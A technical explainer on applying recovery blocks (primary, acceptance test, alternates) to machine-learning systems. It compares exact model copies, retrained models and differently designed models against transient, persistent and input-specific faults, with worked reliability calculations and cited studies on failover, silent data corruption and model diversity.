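# Recovery blocks for machine-learning systems: falling back from one model to another

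## How a recovery block works, and what changes when its parts are trained models

A recovery block lets software keep working when one of its components gives a wrong result. It contains several components that do the same job. The system runs the first, called the primary, on every input, then checks the output with an acceptance test, which passes or rejects it at run time without access to the right answer. If the test rejects the output, the system undoes any changes the primary made and runs the next component, called an alternate, on the same input. This repeats until an output passes or no alternates remain. Computer scientists devised the scheme in the 1970s for hand-written programs. It also applies to trained models, which are programs, mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights fitted to examples.

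For example, a driver-assistance system might use a camera to read speed-limit signs. The car enters a village in winter, and snow covers part of a 30 km/h sign. The primary, a neural network that classifies images of signs, outputs "80", and the system sets the current limit to 80. The acceptance test rejects this because a stored map shows no road in the village with a limit above 50. The system restores the previous limit and runs an alternate, a network of a different design, on the same image. The alternate outputs "30", which passes the test and becomes the current limit. If the alternate had also output "80", the test would have rejected that too. With no third model to call, the recovery block would then have reported failure to the surrounding program, which might keep the previous limit and ask the driver to check.

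The map test can miss an error or raise a false alarm. If the primary had wrongly output "50", the test would have passed it, because 50 is a possible limit in the village. If the council had put up a 60 sign after the map was drawn, the test would have rejected a correct output.

### Randell's scheme

Brian Randell set up the project behind recovery blocks at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne in 1971, according to Newcastle University's *Staff Profile* of him. In 1974 Horning, Lauer and colleagues, in *A Program Structure for Error Detection and Recovery*, described a way of structuring programs that saves the information for a restart automatically, at an overhead they thought tolerable. Randell's paper *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* followed in 1975, and it is the one that Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, credit with introducing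 the recovery block. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, set out the steps in detail while studying flight-control software for NASA. In outline they are:

```
save the state
for each component in (primary, alternate 1, alternate 2, ...):
    restore the saved state        # nothing to undo the first time
    run the component on the input
    if it finished in time and the acceptance test passes:
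        keep its results and leave the recovery block
report failure
```

"State" means the variables that outlive the recovery block, such as the current speed limit in the car. Copying all of them on entry would work but would usually be too inefficient. Melliar-Smith's mechanism instead records a variable's old value just before a component first overwrites it, so it saves exactly what a restoration would need. The programmer does not have to write code for this.

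A component can fail without producing a bad output, for example by dividing by zero or exceeding its time limit. The system treats this as a rejection. The next alternate starts from the restored state and receives no information about the failure. Nobody has to diagnose the fault at run time, because restoring the state undoes everything the failed component did. The system can still log each rejection for the programmers to study afterwards.

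All the components share one acceptance test, which checks that the surrounding program can continue with the result, a weaker requirement than proving the result correct. Melliar-Smith's example is a recovery block that sorts a list of numbers, with a fast sorting routine as the primary, a second routine as the first alternate and the slow but simple bubble sort as the last resort. The test checks that the list is in order and that its sum has not changed. Checking that the new list contains the same numbers as the old one would be more thorough but take longer. Without that check, a faulty routine that turned 1, 5, 3 into 2, 3, 4 would pass, because the result is in order and both lists add up to 9.

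If the last alternate fails, the whole recovery block fails. Recovery blocks can be nested, and when an inner block fails, the system treats this as a failure of the outer block's component that contains it. The system then restores the state from before that component began and tries the outer block's next alternate.

Alternates need not be as good as the primary. In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, a recovery block adds an item to a sequence, and its later alternates provide progressively less, from dropping the item with a warning to starting a new sequence to returning an empty one. He also points to earlier releases of the primary as a plentiful source of alternates. For flight control, he describes a suggestion from NASA staff that engineers keep a simple, very thoroughly validated program as the alternate, with an equally well validated acceptance test. They can then use a newer program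 as the primary, such as one with better fuel economy, without relying on it for the aircraft's safety.

The main alternative to the recovery block is N-version programming, which runs every version of a program on each input and returns the majority answer. *A Survey of Software Fault Tolerance Techniques* (Smith, 1988) compares the two by how many versions must be wrong on an input before the whole system is. Majority voting is unsafe once more than (N − 1)/2 of the N versions are wrong, whereas a recovery block with a perfect acceptance test fails only when all N are. With three versions, two wrong ones can defeat the vote, but the recovery block still works if one is right. That advantage depends on the acceptance test being perfect. Avižienis, who originated N-version programming, observes that the same voting procedure serves any task, whereas someone has to write a new acceptance test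 for each one. But voting can fail when an input has several correct answers, because correct versions may disagree.

### Three kinds of fault, three kinds of alternate

How an alternate can help depends on why the primary's output was wrong. In *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design*, Randell, Lee and Treleaven define a failure as a departure of a system's behaviour from its specification, an error as the incorrect part of the system's internal state, and a fault as the cause of the error. For a neural network, it helps to separate three cases.

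A transient fault is a disturbance that is gone by the time the system repeats the computation. Suppose a stray particle flips one bit in a partial sum while the sign classifier is processing an image. The classifier may output the wrong class. If the system runs the classifier again on the same image, the classifier recomputes the sum and outputs the right class.

A persistent fault is damage that stays until someone repairs it, and corrupted stored weights are the standard example. The same particle can cause either a transient or a persistent fault. In *Resilience Design Patterns*, a report on supercomputers, Hukerikar and Engelmann (2016) class a flipped bit in memory as transient if the program later overwrites it and as permanent otherwise. A network in service reads its weights for every input but does not normally write to them, so a flipped bit in a weight remains, whereas one in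 an intermediate result is overwritten.

The harm depends on which bit flips and on the input. In the common 32-bit format for weights, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit changes it by less than one part in a million. Even a grossly wrong weight has no effect on an input for which the network multiplies it by zero. Hukerikar and Engelmann describe the same effect in programs generally. A persistent fault can therefore produce wrong outputs on some images but not others, which makes it harder to distinguish from the third case.

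An input-specific error is a wrong output that an undamaged model gives on a particular input. With the snow-covered sign, every weight has the value that training gave it and every multiplication is correct, but the model still answers "80" instead of "30". Randell and colleagues count inadequate design as a fault, so this error also has a fault behind it, but nobody can locate it. Melliar-Smith remarks that any of several changes to an algorithm might have prevented a given failure, and that picking one of them as the fault takes judgement. In a network with millions of weights, a great many combinations of small changes would have corrected the answer, so it makes more sense to name the error than the fault.

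The alternates come in three kinds, according to how much they share with the primary. One kind, the replica, is a second instance of the same model with the same weights. It may run on other hardware or from another part of memory, but it computes the same function from images to classes.

Engineers retrain a model of the same design by running the same training procedure again with different random numbers, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. They keep the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) and the kind of training data. The new model has different weights and usually a similar overall accuracy. Ordinary software has no close counterpart, but retraining is roughly like having the same programmers write a program again from the same instructions and produce a version that differs by chance.

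A model of a different design deliberately differs from the primary in its architecture, training data or method. For the sign classifier, it might be a set of decision trees that use measured colours and outlines instead of raw pixels. Engineers call such differences design diversity, and they hope that components with less in common will go wrong on different inputs. Both this model and the retrained one count as independently trained because each comes from its own training run.

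### What changes when models replace programs

Melliar-Smith lists four conditions for a recovery block to deliver the intended reliability: the system's specification must be correct, the acceptance test must recognise errors, the recovery mechanism must work as intended, and the alternates must be independent of one another and of the acceptance test. He thought the last assumption was the most doubtful. INTERSECT's *Recovery Block*, a more recent description written for a software architecture that links scientific instruments, adds that the system should be deterministic, so that the same input and starting state always lead to the same result. Trained models make most of these conditions harder to meet, but they also remove what used to be the biggest practical obstacle.

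That obstacle was the expense of alternates. A second version of a program had to be designed, written and checked separately, and INTERSECT notes that it may need different people as well. Smith reports that the expense pushed researchers towards using students' classroom programs in their experiments. An exact copy of a model, by contrast, needs only memory and hardware. A retrained model needs one more training run, which for a small image classifier may take a few hours of computing and almost no human work, though for the largest language models it is very expensive. A model of a different design takes some engineering, but much less than a second flight-control program. Any team that updates its model regularly also already has the earlier releases that Melliar-Smith recommended as alternates. Such a release is a weaker safeguard than the one he had in mind for aircraft, which was a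 simple program that engineers might have proved correct. The only evidence that an old sign classifier is reliable is usually its test scores and its record on the road.

Having alternates that are easy to obtain doesn't simplify the acceptance test, which is harder to write for trained models than for programs. Randell and colleagues hold that without an authoritative specification one can say nothing about a system's reliability. Melliar-Smith says the test should ideally check every part of the specification that the surrounding program relies on. This is easy for some tasks, such as Smith's example of a recovery block for square roots, which uses Newton's method as the primary and repeated halving of an interval as the alternate. The test squares the answer and compares the result with the original number, allowing a relative difference of one part in 100,000. It is much simpler than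 either method and covers nearly everything a user could want.

Nobody can write a test like that for the sign classifier, because no specification states which arrays of pixels show a 30 sign. That lack is the reason for training a model. The labelled training images take the place of a specification, but they cover only the images that someone labelled. A test that could tell in general whether "30" was the right answer would itself have to be a sign classifier, with errors of its own. So the designer relies on indirect evidence of correctness, such as a map, the model's confidence, or a second model's output. Smith complained that there were no guidelines for developing an acceptance test even for ordinary programs. When a language model writes a program, another program can run it and check the results, but the test will be partial wherever the right answer depends on recognising something.

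Trained models are also expected to make some errors. A wrong result from a sorting routine reveals a bug, which programmers can remove once they have found it in the log. But a sign classifier with 95 per cent accuracy gets 5 per cent of images wrong even when it is working as its makers expect. One rejection is therefore weak evidence that the model is damaged, which makes it harder to decide whether to disable it, meaning to stop using it for later inputs too.

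Frequent errors also change the arithmetic. Melliar-Smith's analysis uses the probability *f* that a component produces an error and the probability *g* that the acceptance test misses it. He assumes that components err independently, and he leaves false alarms out. For a single recovery block with nothing nested inside it, the test catches an error of the primary with probability *d* = (1 − *g*)*f*. With *N* components in all, the recovery block delivers a wrong output with probability

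*gf* (1 + *d* + *d*² + … + *d*ᴺ⁻¹)

and reports failure with probability *d*ᴺ. For a well-tested program *f* is tiny, so *d* is tiny too. The first expression is then practically *gf*, and Melliar-Smith concludes that the number of components hardly matters so long as there are at least two.

As an illustration with figures that might suit a classifier, let *f* be 5 per cent and *g* be 20 per cent. Out of 10,000 images, the primary gets 500 wrong. The test misses 100 of these errors and catches 400. If the alternate is as accurate as the primary and its errors are independent of the primary's, it gets 380 of the 400 right and 20 wrong. The test misses 4 of those 20 errors and catches 16. The system therefore delivers 104 wrong answers and reports failure 16 times. Without the recovery block, it would deliver 500 wrong answers.

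Nearly all of that reduction comes from the test. A system with the same test and no alternate would deliver 100 wrong answers and report failure 400 times. Adding the alternate turns 380 of those failure reports into correct answers and 4 into wrong ones. A third model would change little, since only 16 images would reach it. Whether 380 correct answers justify a second model depends on how bad it is to have no answer, which may not be very bad for a car that can keep its old limit for another minute.

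The figure of 380 also depends entirely on the assumption that the two models err on unrelated images. Each co-failure, where both are wrong on the same image, lowers the number by one. An exact copy of the first model would repeat all 400 of the wrong outputs that the test caught, the test would reject them again, and the system would report failure 400 times, as it would without the copy. The exception is a model that draws its output partly at random, as chatbots commonly do, because its second attempt can differ from its first. Melliar-Smith called the assumption of independence unrealistic for some faults even in programs written by people, who had not all learned from the same images, as two models may have.

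The table below pairs kinds of fault with kinds of alternate. It assumes that the acceptance test has rejected the primary's wrong output, because if the test misses an error, the system never calls an alternate. It leaves out faults in anything the models share, such as a dirty camera lens, which affects the image every model receives.

| Cause of the wrong output | Exact copy | Retrained model of the same design | Model of a different design |
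|---|---|---|---|
| Transient fault | Can help, though running the primary again would do as well | Can help, but offers nothing here that a copy does not | Can help, but offers nothing here that a copy does not |
| Persistent fault | Can help if the copy has its own, undamaged weights | Can help | Can help |
| Input-specific error | Cannot help, unless the model's output is partly random | Can help on inputs where the second training run led to a different answer | Can help on inputs where the different design leads to a different answer |

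## The case for copies of one model

An exact copy cannot correct an error the model makes on a particular input, but many failures have nothing to do with the input. For example, a server may crash, a network link may go down, or a particle may flip a bit during a computation. The model is still sound, so the obvious remedy is to run it again, on another machine if necessary. A copy is the best alternate for these failures because it gives users the same service they had before.

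Suppose the sign classifier runs on one of two chips and that chip loses power. A copy on the other chip gives the same output for every image as the first would have. A different model with the same accuracy would make mistakes on different images. Its confidence scores might also be higher or lower, which would make any threshold that engineers had tuned to the first model unreliable. They would have to validate the second model as thoroughly as the first at every release. With a copy, they validate one model and learn one set of weaknesses. Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* argues for combining different models but acknowledges that preparing and maintaining several is often very expensive.

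A takeover can be fast if the backup is already in memory. Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues measured this in *Practical Considerations for Failure Resilient ML Systems at the Edge*, using image models on small computers linked by Wi-Fi. Each computer sent a signal to a controller every 50 milliseconds. Because the network was unreliable, the controller waited for a longer silence before declaring a failure, and detection took 1.5 seconds on average. Switching to the backup then took about 3 milliseconds, whereas loading a model from disk could take up to half a second.

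A copy needs enough spare computing capacity on the machine that runs it. When a full-size copy of an object detector moved to a computer already running another application, the detector's inference time rose by 17.2 per cent and the other application's by 9.8 per cent. With a smaller variant as the backup, the detector ran 11.8 per cent faster than before and slowed the other application by 8 per cent. However, a smaller variant is not a copy and is usually less accurate.

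### Failover of hosted models

The most common use of copies today is probably failover for hosted language models, which customers reach over the internet. Failover means redirecting requests from a failed service to a backup. Foundry, Microsoft's cloud platform for AI applications, does not do this automatically. Microsoft advises customers to set up the service in two regions, with the same model deployments in each, and to place a gateway in front of both. The gateway is a server that forwards requests and stops using an endpoint that is failing.

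Microsoft's approximate recovery times depend on how much of the second region is running. Recovery takes minutes if both regions are active, 30 minutes to 2 hours if the models are ready but less critical parts are not, and 2 to 8 hours if someone still has to deploy the models. Microsoft gives similar advice to customers who deploy their own models.

This arrangement is close to a recovery block whose acceptance test checks only whether a response arrives in time and without an error code. The test takes little compute and is rarely wrong about an outage, but a response that gives a false date for a battle also passes, so the gateway never calls the copy. Failover therefore makes the service more available but does not make its answers more accurate.

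The two deployments also have to remain copies. Microsoft advises customers to update both regions through the same automated process and to check regularly, for example every quarter, that the models in the second region match those in the first. Jobs that were running when the first region failed do not move across, so the customer has to resubmit them. In Microsoft's default recommendation, both deployments share one pool of computing capacity, so the second protects against an unreachable endpoint but presumably not against a shortage in the pool.

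Where several companies host the same model, a customer can keep the backup with a second company, which also covers an outage of the first company's whole service. This takes more checking because the backup may not be an exact copy. Two companies may offer a model under the same name but run it at different numerical precision or behind different content filters.

### Silent hardware errors

An outage is easy to detect, but hardware can also compute a wrong result without warning. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) distinguishes such silent errors from faults that leave the output unaffected, faults the hardware corrects, and faults it detects but cannot correct. A silent error reaches the output unless another test catches it.

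Meta (2025) puts silent errors at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips engineers traditionally worried about, such as those from cosmic rays. Many silent errors come from silicon defects that show up only with certain data, voltages or temperatures. A flip caused by a cosmic ray will almost certainly not recur on the same chip, but a defective circuit may multiply the same two numbers wrongly again. Meta warns of repeated corruption until engineers find the faulty machine. Using a copy on other hardware for the second run deals with both cases.

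Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feed each token back in as input, so one corrupted token can divert the rest of the answer. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits in three language models on 13 tasks, including mathematics and programming, and found that the models were more vulnerable while processing the prompt and producing the first token than later on. They propose generating the first token twice and comparing the two, which adds one step instead of a whole extra answer. But both attempts reuse the stored results of reading the prompt, so an error in those results would presumably affect both.

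Some damage is obvious enough that almost any acceptance test would catch it. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), which simulates bit flips in model parameters, lists incoherent text and abrupt breakdowns among the possible effects. It also lists drift in meaning, which is much harder to catch because the text may still read well.

The simplest way to detect a transient fault is to run everything twice and compare the results, which doubles the computation. Reviriego, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an earlier attempt to avoid most of this extra computation, described in *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems*. They used two versions of CLIP, which classifies an image by finding the closest of several text descriptions, and BERT, a text model with 110 million parameters. They flipped one random bit in one parameter,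 ran the model, and kept the cases in which the flip changed the output. They then trained a random forest, a set of simple decision trees, to distinguish the model's output scores in those cases from its scores in undisturbed runs.

The random forest checks the scores after each run. If it detects an error, the system runs the model again on the same input. If the forest detects an error again, the system accepts the result anyway, on the assumption that the model has probably just misclassified the input. The scheme therefore lets through errors specific to an input, even after flagging them twice.

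The random forest takes about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 8 to 251 milliseconds for the main models, so nearly all the extra computing time comes from false alarms. Reviriego and colleagues set the alarm threshold to allow a fixed share of needless reruns. The table gives the results with that share set at 10 per cent.

| Main model | Task | Accuracy of the main model | Injected errors caught |
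|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller version | CIFAR-10 (10 classes of image) | 68.7% | 95.4% |
| CLIP, smaller version | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 39.0% | 78.4% |
| CLIP, smaller version | mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| CLIP, larger version | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| CLIP, larger version | CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 98.7% |
| CLIP, larger version | mini-ImageNet | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| BERT | Emotion in a sentence | 92.1% | 99.3% |
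| BERT | Answering questions about a text | 70.4% | 99.3% |

The paper's headline detection rate of over 95 per cent does not hold for the smaller CLIP on the two tasks with 100 classes. Reviriego and colleagues suggest that detection works better when the main model is more accurate, because its normal scores then form a cleaner pattern. Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller CLIP is about equally accurate on CIFAR-10 and mini-ImageNet, yet the random forest caught 95.4 per cent of its errors on CIFAR-10 and only 67.8 per cent on mini-ImageNet.

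The paper measures detection but assumes that a rerun repairs the error, on the grounds that the system loads the parameters afresh for each run, so a flipped bit will be gone the second time. But a rerun would not repair a flip in the stored weights.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) makes a similar assumption. Its experiment injected faults into the training of language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Detecting the faults and recomputing kept the final loss, a measure of prediction error, close to that of fault-free training. But the experiment switched the faults off during recomputation, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification, and it tested training, not models in service. These experiments support rerunning as a repair for faults that disappear, but they don't show how often a real silent error would recur on the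 second run.

### When a copy can give a different answer

Machida points out that running the same model twice on the same input does not make its output more reliable, because without randomness the copy repeats the primary's input-specific errors. The second answer can differ if the copy runs on different hardware, uses random sampling, or receives a changed input.

Running a copy of a model on different hardware can change its output because computers round their results. Two chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different scores. This changes a classifier's answer only when its two highest scores are almost equal, and the new answer is as likely to be worse as better. In a language model the effect can grow, because one different token changes the input for all the later ones. The change still comes from rounding, so it is not a reliable way to correct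 an error.

Sampling is more useful. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature zero, the system always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it draws tokens at random, and less probable tokens are more likely to be chosen. Huang and colleagues had to turn this randomness off to make their experiments repeatable, but a recovery block can leave it on.

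How much retrying the same model helps depends on the question. Suppose an acceptance test accepts one wrong answer in five, independently each time, and never rejects a correct one. It has just rejected the model's first answer, and the system allows three more attempts. If the model answers this question correctly in 40 per cent of its samples, the system has a 68 per cent chance of delivering a correct answer and a 21 per cent chance of delivering a wrong one. If the model is correct in only 1 per cent of its samples, those chances are 2 per cent and 48 per cent. In that case, reporting failure straight away would have been better, because each new attempt is far more likely to deliver a wrong answer than a correct one.

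### Retry blocks and changed inputs

The third way to get a different answer is to change the input, which works even for a deterministic program. *Data diversity* (Ammann and Knight, 1988) describes the retry block, a recovery block with only one program. If the acceptance test rejects the output, the system re-expresses the input, putting it into another form with the same meaning for the task, and runs the program again. It repeats this until an output passes or time runs out.

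The idea rests on the observation that programs often fail only in special cases. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, a progress report to NASA that includes an earlier text of the work, calls the set of inputs on which a program fails its failure region. A retry succeeds if re-expression moves the input out of that region. Let *p* be the probability that the program fails on its first run, and let *Q* be the probability that a re-expressed input fails too. *Q* varies from one failing input to another. With a perfect acceptance test and *n* retries, the retry block fails with probability

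*p* × E[*Q*ⁿ]

where E stands for the average over failing inputs. The spread of *Q* matters as much as its average. If *Q* is 0.5 for every failing input, three retries leave an eighth of the failures. If it is 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half, the average is the same, but half of the failures remain however often the system retries.

Ammann and Knight tested this on faults in programs that students had written for a simulated missile-defence task. The inputs included radar points with coordinates between −40 and 40. Re-expression moved each point a small fixed distance in a random direction, on the assumption that radar readings are imprecise anyway. One retry almost eliminated failures from four of the seven faults they studied, even when the points moved by only 0.001. For the other three, the effect depended on the distance. With three retries and moves of 0.001, the probability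 of failure was 99, 97 and 80 per cent of its original value. With moves of 0.1, it fell to 75, 7 and 3 per cent. These figures come from the formula above, with *Q* estimated by re-expressing each failing input 50 times, so they assume an acceptance test that never errs.

Larger moves took more inputs out of the failure regions, but made it harder to claim that the new input was equivalent to the old one. The original experiment had rounded coordinates to the nearest 0.1, which changes each by at most 0.05. A move of 0.1 can change a coordinate by more than that, so it is legitimate only if the radar is less precise than the rounding.

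For a trained model, re-expression might mean cropping an image, rotating it by a few degrees or rephrasing a question. Machida also suggests a second camera at a different angle. If a model errs on the first input with probability *f*, and after such an error also errs on the second with probability *β*, both answers are wrong with probability *βf*. With Machida's values of 0.2 for *f* and 0.4 for *β*, that is 8 per cent. Two equally accurate models that shared half of their errors would both be wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, so changing the input can in principle prevent more joint errors than adding a second model. But these values are assumptions, and Machida left the measurements to later work.

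Changing the input is most likely to help when something incidental caused the error, such as glare along one edge of the image or odd phrasing in the question. Cropping can remove the glare but not snow covering the digits on a speed limit sign, though a photograph taken a second later from closer up might show enough of the digits.

The change must also preserve the correct answer or alter it in a known way. If the system rotates an image before looking for pedestrians, it has to rotate their positions back afterwards. Turning a picture of a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and mirroring a sign for a left-hand bend makes it a sign for a right-hand bend. A crop may cut off the small plate that limits a sign to lorries. Such errors are easier to overlook in text. If "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" is reworded as "Is ibuprofen safe to take?", the model could reasonably answer "yes, for most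 adults". That answer would be dangerous for the person who asked the original question, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The acceptance test should therefore compare the new output with the original input, not with the re-expressed one.

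## The case for independently trained models

Running the same model again cannot help if the model never learned to handle that kind of input, but a different model may have learned it. In Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns by sliding small filters across an image, misread 3 of 45 stop signs in a set of Belgian traffic signs. It still misread all three after Machida shifted the images, rotated them or added noise. A simpler network without filters made more errors on the whole test set, 247 against 130, but it read all 45 stop signs correctly, so it could have corrected all three errors if used as an alternate.

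Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020) point out in *New Wine in an Old Bottle* that another version of a trained model takes more computation but no more programming, so an independently trained alternate doesn't need a second programming team.

Trained models also have more errors to correct. The slides for the same work, *N-Version Programming for ML Components* (2020), point out that engineers usually measure the reliability of hand-written components in "nines" (such as 99.9 or 99.99 per cent), whereas deep neural networks were commonly 75 to 90 per cent accurate. Critics of N-version programming had said that versions tend to fail together on difficult inputs, so the gain did not justify the expense. Expense is a weaker objection when versions are cheap, but models can still fail together.

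A recovery block limits the extra computation because the alternate model runs only after the first model's output is rejected, although the alternate takes up memory all the time.

### Ways of making models differ

Engineers can vary the random seed, the sample of training data, the architecture, the training method or the sensor between models. These changes are listed by how much they should make the models differ, from least to most, but experiments only partly support this order.

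Changing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, takes one training run and produces another model of the same design. Everything else stays the same, so if the training images include no snow-covered signs, neither model will have trained on any. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) nevertheless lists different starting weights as a way to avoid models failing identically, as copies do, along with different subsets of the data and different kinds of model.

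Training each model on a different sample of the data also requires one run per model, and each model loses some accuracy because it sees fewer examples. Machida notes that engineers normally use all the data they have to build the best single model. Random samples from one collection also contain its wrong labels, in roughly the same proportion as the whole. *D-semble* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025) lists reports of wrong labels in public datasets, including about 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 20 per cent in a collection of chest X-rays. Collecting and labelling a separate set of images would avoid carrying over these errors, but the labelling may cost far more than the training.

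Using a different architecture takes a training run and some tuning. Standard software libraries offer many architectures, so engineers rarely have to invent one. They can choose networks with different depths or layer types, or use a transformer alongside older designs, as Afrin and Machida do in *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*. Models with different architectures may still learn the same misleading pattern if it is common in the training data.

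The alternate can use a different training method instead of a neural network. For small images, it might be a random forest or a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest margin it can find. A random forest trains and runs quickly, so it can take less computation than another neural network, but both methods are often less accurate on images.

A second sensor also protects against faults in the input. A second camera may have a clean lens when the first one's is dirty, and a thermal camera can show a pedestrian whom an ordinary camera misses in the dark. But each vehicle then needs more hardware, and a new type of sensor needs its own labelled training data. According to *N-version Machine Learning System*, a page by Machida's group at the Laboratory for System Dependability, altering the image in software costs much less than a second model. However, altering the image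 cannot add anything that the camera failed to record.

Chan and colleagues compared architecture with two other sources of difference between models. They trained groups of three small image classifiers on data with 10 to 50 per cent of the labels deliberately made wrong, and combined each group's outputs by majority vote. The models in a group differed in architecture, in data sample, or in the point during a single training run at which the researchers saved them. Saving several models, or snapshots, from one run takes less computation than training each model separately, but snapshots are not independently trained.

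Groups with different architectures did best overall, although the others sometimes beat them, particularly on chest X-rays and when half the labels were wrong. The comparison also gave them an advantage, because Chan and colleagues could form 35 groups of three from seven architectures and report the best, whereas they had only seven groups of each other type.

Machida compared architectures, training methods and altered inputs on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and 2,520 images of Belgian traffic signs. For each set, the starting point was a small convolutional network. The table shows how many of that network's errors were avoided by at least one of the alternatives.

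| Other attempts | Digits: errors corrected, out of 109 | Traffic signs: errors corrected, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest and support vector machine | 43 | 44 |
| Two neural networks with other architectures | 80 | 66 |
| Same network on shifted, rotated and noisy images | 66 | 43 |

These figures are upper limits for a recovery block, because they assume an acceptance test that rejects every wrong output and passes every correct one. They also come from one trained model of each kind. A majority vote would lose many of the corrections, because when only one model is right, the others outvote it.

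Changing the training method helped less than changing the architecture, although one would expect it to help more because the models then share less. Accuracy is probably part of the reason. On the digits, the random forest and the support vector machine made 293 and 296 errors, while the two other neural networks made 155 and 89. A model that is often wrong gives fewer correct answers to fall back on, even if its mistakes are unusual.

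The traffic sign results give some support to the expected order. The support vector machine corrected 37 of the first network's errors, though it made 294 itself. The better of the two other neural networks made only 157 errors but corrected slightly fewer of the first network's (34). So a less accurate model can be the better alternate if it is different enough from the first.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines the same trade-off in programs written by language models. Redundancy adds little when strong versions fail together, and weak versions can remain unreliable even if they fail independently. The paper therefore reports both the reliability of a majority vote and the share of the gain expected under independence that the vote achieves. Engineers could calculate a similar share for a recovery block. In the earlier example,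 the alternate would correct 380 errors if failures were independent. If it corrected only 190, it would achieve half the expected gain.

Chan and colleagues offer some evidence that engineers should consider disagreement as well as accuracy when they choose models. They measured how much the models in each group disagreed when 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong. That measure accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the groups' accuracy when 50 per cent of the labels were wrong, while accuracy at 10 per cent accounted for only 39 per cent. The result concerns voting and very bad training data, so it may not hold for a recovery block with well-labelled data, but disagreement is easy to measure on a test set.

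### Model diversity and input diversity

In his 2019 work on N-version models, Machida separated the benefit of a different model from that of a different input. His measure for models is the overlap between their errors. Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the sets of inputs on which the two models err. Then

*α* = |*E*₁ ∩ *E*₂| / min(|*E*₁|, |*E*₂|)

where the bars stand for the size of a set. If one model errs on 100 images, the other on 150, and both on 50 of the same images, *α* is 0.5. His measure for inputs is *β*, which, as before, is the chance that an error recurs on a second input. Low values of *α* and *β* mean high diversity.

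Machida counts the system as failing only when both outputs are wrong. He was writing about models that run side by side, but the same condition applies to a two-model recovery block with a perfect acceptance test. If the first model errs with probability *f*₁ and is at least as accurate as the second, two models with one input fail with probability *αf*₁, compared with *βf*₁ for one model with two inputs. When the models are equally accurate, adding a second model is better than adding a second input if *α* is smaller than *β*. With Machida's illustrative values, a second input was better, but a second model would have been better if *α* had been 0.3 instead of 0.5.

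A system can also change both, for example by giving the alternate an image from another camera. Suppose the first model has erred on the first image. It would err on the second image too with probability *β*, and in that case the second model errs there with probability *α*. With probability 1 − *β*, the first model would get the second image right, and the second model then errs at the rate at which it errs on such images generally. The probability that both outputs are wrong is

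*f*₁ × [*αβ* + (1 − *β*)(*f*₂ − *αf*₁) / (1 − *f*₁)]

where *f*₂ is the second model's error rate. With Machida's values of 0.2 for both error rates, 0.5 for *α* and 0.4 for *β*, this comes to 5.5 per cent. The shortened formula at the end of his derivation gives 6 per cent, because it does not quite follow from the steps before it.

Changing both the model and the input is not always best. If the two models never erred on the same image (*α* = 0), they would never fail together when given the same image. Giving the second model a different image would raise the joint failure rate to 3 per cent with Machida's other values, because the second model might get the new image wrong. The full formula implies that a second input improves a two-model system only when *α* is larger than *f*₂, meaning that the models err together more often than they would by chance. Trained models usually do, so a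 second camera would normally help.

The calculation is probably too optimistic about changing both the model and the camera. It assumes that if the first model would get the second image right, the second model is no more likely to fail on that image than on any other the first model gets right. But the second image may still show a sign half covered in snow, which could make it harder than most of those images. The formulas mainly show what engineers need to measure before choosing between a second model and a second camera.

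### A calculation with many versions

Gujarati and colleagues asked what might happen if computation were cheap enough to run tens or hundreds of versions. They modelled persistent hardware faults, starting from the reliability of a single model with *x* faults:

*R*(*x*) = *αe*^(−*βx*)

The letters mean something different from Machida's. Here *α* is the accuracy without any faults, which is below 100 per cent, and *β* determines how quickly faults reduce it. Gujarati and colleagues fitted the curve to published measurements of neural networks running on faulty accelerator chips, which speed up the multiplications that networks need. They did this for MNIST and for TIMIT, a speech-recognition task. For TIMIT the result, in per cent, was

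*R*(*x*) = 77.4*e*^(−0.11*x*)

The undamaged model is right 77.4 per cent of the time. Five faults reduce this to about 45 per cent and ten faults to about 26 per cent.

To represent partial similarity, they imagined each model as two parts. One part is the same in all versions, and faults with a common cause make it fail in all of them together. The other part varies, and its failures are independent. A weighted geometric mean joins the two. If *d* is the diversity percentage, written as a fraction, a version's reliability is

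*R*_shared(*x*)^(1 − *d*) × *R*_varying(*x*)^*d*

Gujarati and colleagues gave both parts the same reliability, *R*(*x*), so a single version has reliability *R*(*x*) whatever the value of *d*. With *d* at 50 per cent and no faults, for example, each factor is the square root of 0.774, about 0.88, and their product is 0.774. The split matters only when the system has several versions, because *d* then determines how much of each version can fail separately from the others.

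One study compared two ways of running the versions. In sequential execution, a persistent fault affects the shared parts of all versions together, as would be expected if they took turns on the same damaged chip. In concurrent execution, the shared parts fail independently, as they might on separate chips. With 50 per cent diversity and two versions required to agree, adding versions always helped, up to the maximum of 64. Concurrent execution was generally more reliable, though beyond a certain number of faults some sequential systems outperformed some concurrent ones.

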